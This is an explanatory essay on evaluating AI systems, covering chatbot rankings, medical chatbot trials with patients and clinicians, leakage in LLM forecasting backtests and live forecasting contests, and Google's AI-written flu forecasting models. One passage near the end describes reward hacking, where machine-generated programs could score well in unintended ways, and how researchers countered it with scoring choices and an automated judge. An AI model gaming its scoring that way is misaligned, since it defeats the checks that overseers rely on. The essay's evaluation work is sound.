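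There is some evidence that the order of the models depends on the task. Since June 2026, Arena has run a separate ranking of AI agents, based partly on what users do, such as whether they download the files an agent has made or complain about its work. In the same week, Claude Fable 5.2 came first in that ranking by a wide margin and seventh in the vote on text answers. A company that wants to know which model suits its staff could draw 1,000 of their requests at random and have the staff vote blind on the answers. The standard error of the win rate would be about 1.6 percentage points, far larger than on a million Arena votes, but the sample would come from the people the company wants to know about.

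## Medical chatbots: exam results and results with people

Arena's voters pick the answer they prefer, but someone asking a chatbot about a headache needs an answer that leads to the right decision. Companies and researchers have mostly tested medical chatbots on exam questions and written cases, where the best models now do at least as well as doctors. But in an Oxford study, members of the public made no better decisions with chatbots than with a web search.

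### Where the scores stand

The most widely used medical benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, with a pass mark of about 60%. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% of such questions correctly, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the researchers also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. All three outscored two specialised tools for clinicians, which got 89.6% and 88.4%.

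Models have also outperformed people on harder questions that combine text with medical images. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored about 24 percentage points higher in reasoning than human experts who did not yet have a medical licence. The older GPT-4o scored lower than those experts on most of the skills tested.

OpenAI's HealthBench uses realistic health conversations and criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% on this kind of task in the *Nature Medicine* study, ahead of Gemini at 79.3% and Claude at 77.0%, though it may have had an advantage on its own developer's benchmark. The scores are also easy to misread because they vary widely between versions of the benchmark. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4o gets 32.0% on the full benchmark, 0% on the hard version, and 88.7% on a version limited to criteria validated by at least two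 physicians.

Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* covers newer models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 61 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52. Only 40% of the index comes from health-specific tests, and the rest measures more general skills such as office work and reading long documents.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also compares the company's models directly with doctors. Physicians answered typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is free to all ChatGPT users, above those written by the first group. The reviewers judged the text of the answers, not what a patient would do after reading them.

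### Giving chatbots to the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested that step with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to imagine they were the patient, choose one of five levels of care (from staying at home to calling an ambulance), and name the conditions that might be responsible. The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

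The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which could search the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Most participants did two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

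| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Alone, chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models had done alone. In every chatbot group, less than 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition, and less than 44.2% gave the right level of care, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. The control group was about as good at choosing the level of care and clearly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds. At that ratio, if a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would.

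This baseline was hard to beat, because British patients can read good free advice on the NHS website. Chatbots might compare better in a country without such a site. The participants also earned £2.25 for acting out symptoms they didn't have. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to think clearly.

### Where information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 69% when they had to learn about it from a participant. At most 34.5% of participants then included one in their final answer. As a rough calculation,

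0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

where 0.72 is the fraction of the models' success that survived the conversation, and 0.50 is the fraction that then survived the participant's choice of a final answer. So more was lost after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

The scoring may exaggerate the total loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours a model that lists many possibilities over people, who named an average of 1.33 conditions. The gap was smaller for the level of care, which had only one right answer per scenario, with 56% correct for the models alone and up to 44% for their users.

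Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's replies could be.

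The models also made mistakes. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room, although these symptoms can mean meningitis even when the headache doesn't start suddenly. In another conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

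Participants who got a correct suggestion still had to recognise it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. But with only ten scenarios per model,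 the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

### A model that checks a clinician's work

Results may be better when a professional describes the case and judges the model's reply. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. A tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o, one of the models from the Oxford study, to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for moderate concerns. For serious concerns, it opens a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Officers had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

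*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits) in the group with AI. This is good evidence that the tool improved the records, but weaker evidence that it improved care, because it also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

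A trial at the same clinics measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585.

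Reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes, which had 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

Useful advice went unused here too. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in just 28% of cases.

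Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public describes how Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would normally have missed the problem and credits the AI tool with helping her. A specialist then diagnosed a heart defect. The benefit of that diagnosis might not show up in the results of a trial that stops after two weeks, though one case can't show how often this happens.

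### Other trials with patients

Other results from 2026 are mixed. In a trial with 400 participants, a chatbot for maternal health made practically no difference to anxiety or depression after 12 months (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*). A therapy chatbot did reduce symptoms in another trial (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*), but its control group was on a waiting list, which is much easier to outperform than the help people would otherwise find for themselves.

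There is also some encouraging evidence on the Oxford study's question. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* that patients chose more suitable care after using an AI symptom checker.

Google's AMIE chatbot takes the patient's medical history itself, so the patient doesn't have to know which symptoms matter. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for safety reasons, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off.

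### What results on old models can show

The three models in the Oxford study came out in April and May 2024. The researchers finished collecting data that October, submitted the paper in May 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the models were nearly two years old. The Penda trial appeared about eleven months after its last patient enrolled. As late as November 2026, *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, 2026) reported a pilot trial that used GPT-4o with 45 kidney patients.

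An obvious objection is that such results are weak evidence about today's models. On HealthBench, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.8%, almost twice GPT-4o's score. Newer models may also be less prone to the problem seen in the Oxford conversations. The physicians who reviewed answers for OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for necessary information less often than older models or other physicians did.

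Bean and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that newer models would probably do better on benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether users would benefit. They were less careful in an online summary, writing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". Their study was of 2024 models, so it can't establish that this is true in 2026.

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter replied to the objection in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (March 2026). He agrees that nobody should care whether one obsolete model beat another. But if models from several companies all fail in the same way, the cause may be a limit of the technology rather than a flaw in one product. All three chatbots in the Oxford study did much better when given the full scenario than when working with a person. Reiter adds that family doctors often find getting accurate information from patients the hardest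 part of diagnosis. He also says that anyone who claims a newer model does much better with users should have to show it in an experiment.

Reiter is right about who has to provide the evidence, and getting information from patients will probably still be difficult after these models are replaced. But how much harm that difficulty causes depends on the model as well as the patient. A chatbot that asks better questions will miss fewer symptoms, and one that makes fewer wrong suggestions will give its users an easier choice. METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced programmers also came from a careful experiment with people, and it was out of date within about a year. The Oxford study is strong evidence that exam scores can't replace tests with users, but it tells us little about how well people do with the chatbots of late 2026.

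### What would settle the question

Repeating the Oxford study with current models would be fairly cheap and quick. Its participants earned less than £3,000 in total, and collecting the data took eight weeks. The code and scenarios are public, but newer models may have seen the scenarios in training, so the researchers would need to write new ones. They should also retest GPT-4o to check that any improvement comes from the newer model and not from easier scenarios.

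For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. To tell 45% from 55%, that is about 390, fewer than each group had in the Oxford study.

The control group would be harder to design now than in 2024, when AI summaries in search results were still uncommon. OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week now ask ChatGPT about health, so many participants would use a chatbot if told to do what they normally do. The study might need one group that searches without AI and another that can use any method.

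Even then, the participants would be making decisions about imaginary illnesses. A trial of whether real patients get better needs far more people, because treatment rarely fails. The Penda trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the same formula, detecting a drop of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, takes about 10,800 patients per group, more than twice as many as the trial had. The real number is higher because patients who see the same officer are not independent. For modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients in total. The model would probably be obsolete before such a trial ended, so the researchers would have to plan for upgrades and test the service as a whole instead of one model. Penda's tool would allow that, because its designers built it to work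 with any model.

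## Forecasting by language models: leaked tests and live tests

A medical chatbot can be obsolete before a trial of it ends. Forecasts are easier to test because they can be checked against events, often within weeks. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, announced a forecasting bot that it called superhuman, but the evidence for that claim was poor. By the summer of 2026, though, the best AI systems performed about as well as top human forecasters in live tests.

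### From a question to a score

The 2024 bot, FiveThirtyNine, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user typed a question, such as whether Donald Trump would win that year's election. The model wrote search queries, summarised the articles it found, and weighed the reasons for and against. It then chose a tentative probability, checked it and gave a final figure, which was 52% for the Trump question. Many later systems average several such forecasts, often from different models.

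Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. For one question it is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A bot that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Testers average the scores over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p will on average score

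(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating. The second term comes from luck, which no forecaster can avoid, and its size depends on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A Brier score therefore means little unless the forecasters being compared answered the same questions.

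An average score can hide how a forecaster's skill differs across types of question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the toss-ups scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another forecaster, who knows nothing special about the rare events but lowers the toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15, looks better with an average of about 0.10.

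Some researchers also report accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. This measure gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score.

### How past events give themselves away

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often run a backtest. They ask the model about events that have already happened and try to limit it to information from before the outcome, which is hard to do.

A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023, and the model normally responded that it had no information about later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to November 15. Officials had announced that meeting only a week beforehand. The researchers could not be sure this was leakage, because newspapers had discussed a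 November visit in October and the answer might have been a guess. Developers publish cutoff dates to warn users about outdated answers, and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore information from after a given date doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

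Web search causes further leaks. Testers use a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages, but many websites update a page and keep its original date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result, dated January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October.

Unaltered old pages can also reveal later events, because today's search engine selects which ones to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the Covid pandemic.

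The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. A bot that knows the date of the test can work this out without any forecasting skill. Similarly, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be settled by 2024 only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found such giveaways in at least 3.8% of one dataset and 10% of another.

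Questions that a computer generates from old news reports can be worse, because their wording can give away the answer. One question in such a dataset was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which hardly anybody would ask unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset correctly.

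Paleka and colleagues argued that readers could not trust the published results because these faults could have let the models take shortcuts. They had no proof that the faults had inflated any of the results.

### The "superhuman" bot

The Center for AI Safety based its claim on a backtest. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested their bot on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into a crowd forecast. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the crowd's was 87.0%. If accuracy here means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, the bot beat the crowd by about one question. The researchers called the bot superhuman because a crowd usually forecasts better than its individual members.

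The Brier scores were less flattering. In *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field, Metaculus gives them as 0.0999 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd, so the bot was slightly worse. It moved ahead, with 0.0934, only after the researchers had applied Platt scaling, which adjusts every forecast by the same formula:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

With a = 0 and b = 1.5, for example, a forecast of 80% becomes 89% and one of 20% becomes 11%. This helps a forecaster whose probabilities are too close to 50%. But FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems and declared its conflict of interest, suggested a fairer test in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. It would adjust the crowd's forecasts in the same way and check whether the bot still won.

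Other objections appeared within days on the web forum LessWrong, under the post *AI forecasting bots incoming*. One reader tried an example question from the announcement, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. With the date filter set to October 2023, the first search result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code looked for the date of the latest update, but doubted that websites recorded that date reliably.

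Danny Halawi, who had built his own forecasting system, ran the bot's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, which put the bot about halfway between the crowd and someone who always answers 50%. Halawi also noticed that GPT-4o knew who had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question.

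Another reader asked the bot whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon. The bot gave a 35% chance before 2030 and a 30% chance before 2040. These forecasts can't both be right, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

Halawi's rerun was informal, and one commenter wanted somebody to check it before relying on it. Still, it was the only result on questions clearly newer than the stated cutoff, and it contradicted the claim. FutureSearch still accepted a weaker version of the claim. It was fairly confident that AI could already forecast better than average people, and even some experienced forecasters, but thought it very unlikely that any system was close to the crowd's accuracy. Metaculus offered to pay the bot's running costs if the team entered it in a live contest.

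Many scientists have made similar mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan's leakage survey covered 17 fields at first and has grown into an online list of 648 affected papers in 30 fields, last updated in May 2024. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they cover only fields where someone looked for and found it. It was very common in some of those fields. A review of 171 papers in law found faults in 156, and the faults included temporal leakage, where information from after the prediction date gets into the model.

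Kapoor and Narayanan add that a claim may still be true despite such a failure, but either the evidence for it is insufficient or it is true only in narrower circumstances.

### ForecastBench and the gap to superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute launched a live test called ForecastBench in 2024. It asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers can't have leaked into a model's training data. A computer generates about half the questions by filling in templates from databases. These ask, for example, whether a share price or the number of armed clashes in a region will rise. The others come from Metaculus and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

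The institute compares the models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, the superforecasters beat the best model.

A year later the gap had narrowed. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best model in their sample, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The median member of the public had fallen over the year from second place, behind the superforecasters, to 22nd. Based on the rate of improvement, the institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

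*AIA Forecaster* (2025) made the next claim of parity, reporting a score of 0.108, statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' 0.111. Both rounds again used questions that had already resolved, and the researchers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. They also tested the system live against market prices, but on only 64 questions, which they said were too few to tell which was more accurate.

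### The parity finding of July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result from live forecasts in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, has another model examine their reasoning, and then produces a final probability.

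The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the superforecasters ahead by at least the observed gap 41% of the time. Two systems from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. None of these is low enough to show that the superforecasters were better.

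A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence of equality. FutureSearch had criticised a 2024 paper for treating a group of models as equivalent to a human crowd after 31 questions. The paper's margin for "equivalent" was so wide that answering 50% every time would have qualified. ForecastBench has far more questions, and the models had been catching up for two years, so parity is a reasonable reading of its results. The institute called parity "likely" and considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

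The models were stronger on database questions, where they had caught up with the superforecasters in May. In an early ranking for these questions alone, 17 entries were above the superforecasters. A model can look up long series of figures much faster than a person can. Market questions more often call for judgment about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

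The superforecasters in the comparison had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, on other questions, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the new ones. It warned that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which improves accuracy. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right that the test didn't show them at their best.

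Its other main objection was that the models may copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared all the entries with those prices. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 had done worse on market questions than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

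So a forecaster who repeated the market price would have been hard to beat. The price is the baseline, as the previous week's figure was for Google Flu Trends. The parity between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions mainly shows that both were about as good as that baseline. Paleka and colleagues had recommended measuring how much a system adds to the crowd's forecast, and by that measure neither had clearly added anything.

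Live tests are subject to selection effects too. In September 2024, a bot could have answered questions about American politics in 2025 as if one result of the presidential election were certain. It would have had a roughly even chance of doing extremely well on every question that depended on the winner. Among several hundred entries, the top one may rank first partly because of this kind of luck.

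### A contest in which nobody can copy the crowd

Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* describes the site's live comparison, in which bots and paid professional forecasters must both answer before the crowd's forecast is shown, so neither can copy it. The professionals are ten people with strong records on the site. They answer new questions each time, which keeps the human results up to date.

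The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. If the professionals gave the true outcome 70% and the bots gave it 57%, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means a tie. The first five rows below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The final interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

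| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The professionals were far ahead until mid-2025, but their lead had almost disappeared by 2026. In the summer round, their lead was much smaller than the margin of error, so either side could actually have been ahead by several points.

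These scores are for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a typical bot was still well behind. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The combined forecasts of ten good bots were about as accurate as those of ten good people, on questions where neither group could see the crowd's forecast. This supports the ForecastBench finding and avoids its two biggest weaknesses, the old human baseline and the visible prices. Google has entered a similar live public contest for flu forecasts.

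Alexander (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Decision-makers often need answers to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, but it is less clear how well AI handles these.

### What the failed demonstration could not show

The critics of 2024 were right about the evidence. But a leaky test can give a high score whether or not a model can forecast, so discovering the leak should return readers to what they believed before they saw the score, not make them more doubtful than they were then. Halawi's rerun did provide evidence against the bot, but it tested only one system, built on GPT-4o, and could not show what later models would do.

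The Center for AI Safety had announced its bot partly in reply to the election forecaster Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 15 or 20 years to become superhuman at forecasting. Bastani and colleagues report that by autumn 2025 Silver still expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, a lower bar, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity about nine months after that article and 22 months after the Center's claim.

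Some sceptics changed their minds as results came in. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing in 2025 that even the strongest models were no match for top human forecasters on questions about politics and society. De Neufville thinks that judgment was probably right at the time, but that AI has since come close to matching them. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, describes the bots' high rankings in recent open tournaments as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. One explanation for the improvement is that a model can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents.

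Even sound live results could mislead if projected too simply. The bots' score against the professionals was worse in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, and a line through those four rounds would have shown them falling further behind. The institute based its projection on the improvement from one model to the next across many questions. Its range covered about two years, and its central date was only four months after the parity announcement.

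## Google's return to flu forecasting in a live public contest

In September 2026, eleven years after Google closed the Google Flu Trends website, Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that the CDC had found the company's new AI model the best at forecasting flu hospital admissions. The ranking covers the 2025–26 season and comes from a live test run by the CDC, whose own figures the model had to predict. A year earlier, Google researchers had reported that their system beat the CDC's combined forecast for Covid, but that test used old data and had serious data leakage.

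### How FluSight works

The CDC has run its forecasting contest, FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little flu. Teams from universities, companies and government agencies forecast weekly flu hospital admissions for every state, Washington, D.C., and the country as a whole. They submit new forecasts each week for up to four weeks ahead. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), the latest contest ran from November 22, 2025 to May 20, 2026.

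Teams submit ranges as well as a central estimate. An 80% interval of 400 to 600 admissions, for example, means that the team sees an 80% chance that the true number will fall between those limits. The score for one interval is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) · d

where l and u are the lower and upper limits, d is the distance by which the true number falls outside them (zero if it falls inside), and α is the chance of a miss that the interval allows for, here 0.2. Lower scores are better. The first term penalises wide intervals and the second penalises misses. With α = 0.2, each admission outside the interval costs 10 points.

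| 80% interval | Score if hospitals admit 550 | Score if hospitals admit 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 450–550 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 400–600 | 200 | 700 |
| 300–700 | 400 | 400 |

An overconfident team scores well in some weeks and very badly in others, and a team that always gives huge ranges never scores well. Teams earn the best average score when their intervals match the real uncertainty. Google Flu Trends published a single number, so its users could not see how uncertain an estimate was.

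The weighted interval score (WIS) combines a central estimate, m, with K intervals of different widths:

WIS = [½ · |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Here y is the true number of admissions. With a central estimate of 500 and only the 400–600 interval, the WIS is 30 if hospitals admit 550 people and about 97 if they admit 650. If a team shrank all its intervals to a single number, its WIS would equal the absolute error. The score is in units of admissions, so a few large states and the weeks around the peak can dominate an average.

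The CDC then compares each model's WIS with that of a baseline forecast that admissions will stay at the previous week's level. Much the same rule outperformed Google Flu Trends. A model with a relative WIS below 1 did better than the baseline.

### The 2025–26 results

The CDC received forecasts from 34 teams using 53 models and scored the 39 models that had submitted at least 75% of the forecasts. Only 12 of those consistently beat the baseline, which was the previous week's figure, in every jurisdiction.

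One of the 12 was the CDC's own combined forecast, or ensemble, which it builds from the teams' submissions and uses in its public messages. It came seventh. An ensemble is hard to beat because the errors of different models partly cancel out. If n models each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, their average has a typical error of

s · √((1 + (n − 1) · r) / n)

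The average of ten forecasts that are each typically off by 100 admissions would be off by about 32 if their errors were unrelated, but by about 74 if the correlation between their errors were 0.5. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) therefore argues that modelling teams should look for real diversity as well as accuracy. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, while no single type of model was consistently ahead.

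The same study found that teams tended to forecast better the more years they had taken part, which makes Google's win in its first season more impressive. But six models finished above the ensemble, and at least four of them were not Google's, since Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a scoring report from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists only two flu entries from Google. Google's forecasts were also part of the ensemble they were competing with, since CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists one of Google's models among the contributors.

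A rank doesn't show how large the lead was. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the system, is worded more carefully than the announcement. It reports that the model "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC's ensembles for flu, Covid and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus, another common winter infection). Google Research's *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* shows the model with the best season average for all three diseases. The Covid and RSV results make it less likely that the flu win was a fluke, although all three forecasts came from the same system in the same winter.

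Forecasts got worse when flu levels changed quickly. National admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. Even the ensemble's 95% ranges missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January, when hospitals would most want a warning. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes similar trouble the year before. Many of the models there predicted that severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January, but the decline began in mid-February.

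### How an AI system built the model

Google's researchers used a system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) to write the flu model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) had introduced ERA, which can work on any problem where a computer can score the answer. A language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs it on past data and calculates its error. The language model then rewrites the program to reduce the error. A method called tree search keeps track of all the versions and chooses which one to develop next. It mostly picks promising versions but also returns to others, in case the current best one can't be improved further.

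Many of the programs combine known methods. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a commentary by a scientist who has built flu and Covid forecasting models, describes several from the Covid work. One combined an epidemiological equation for how infections produce new ones with a statistical model that follows recent trends. Another started from the average level for the time of year and used machine learning to predict departures from it.

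ERA's search selects from many attempts, as Google's search through 50 million queries did. Suppose ERA tries 1,000 equally good programs, and chance raises or lowers each one's measured error by a typical 2%. The best of them would then look about 6.5% better than it is. In practice, luck would add less, because similar programs make similar errors on the same data. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that repeated searching against one set of held-out data can overfit the choice of model.

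A program can also earn a good score in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Martinson and colleagues found that scoring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. On that scale, forecasting 110 admissions when there were 100 is as bad as forecasting 1,100 when there were 1,000, so large states count for less. The researchers also had an automated judge check that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to use.

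For the live season, the team combined several of the machine-written programs instead of relying on the one with the best past score. That reduces the damage if one of them had scored well only by luck. But the strongest protection was the live contest, because a program can't fit chance patterns in data that don't exist yet.

### The earlier win on old data

The Covid test shows how much this protection matters. Aygün and colleagues reported that 14 of ERA's programs outperformed the CDC's Covid ensemble for the 2024–25 season. The version later published in *Nature* gave an average WIS of 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the ensemble, an 11% improvement.

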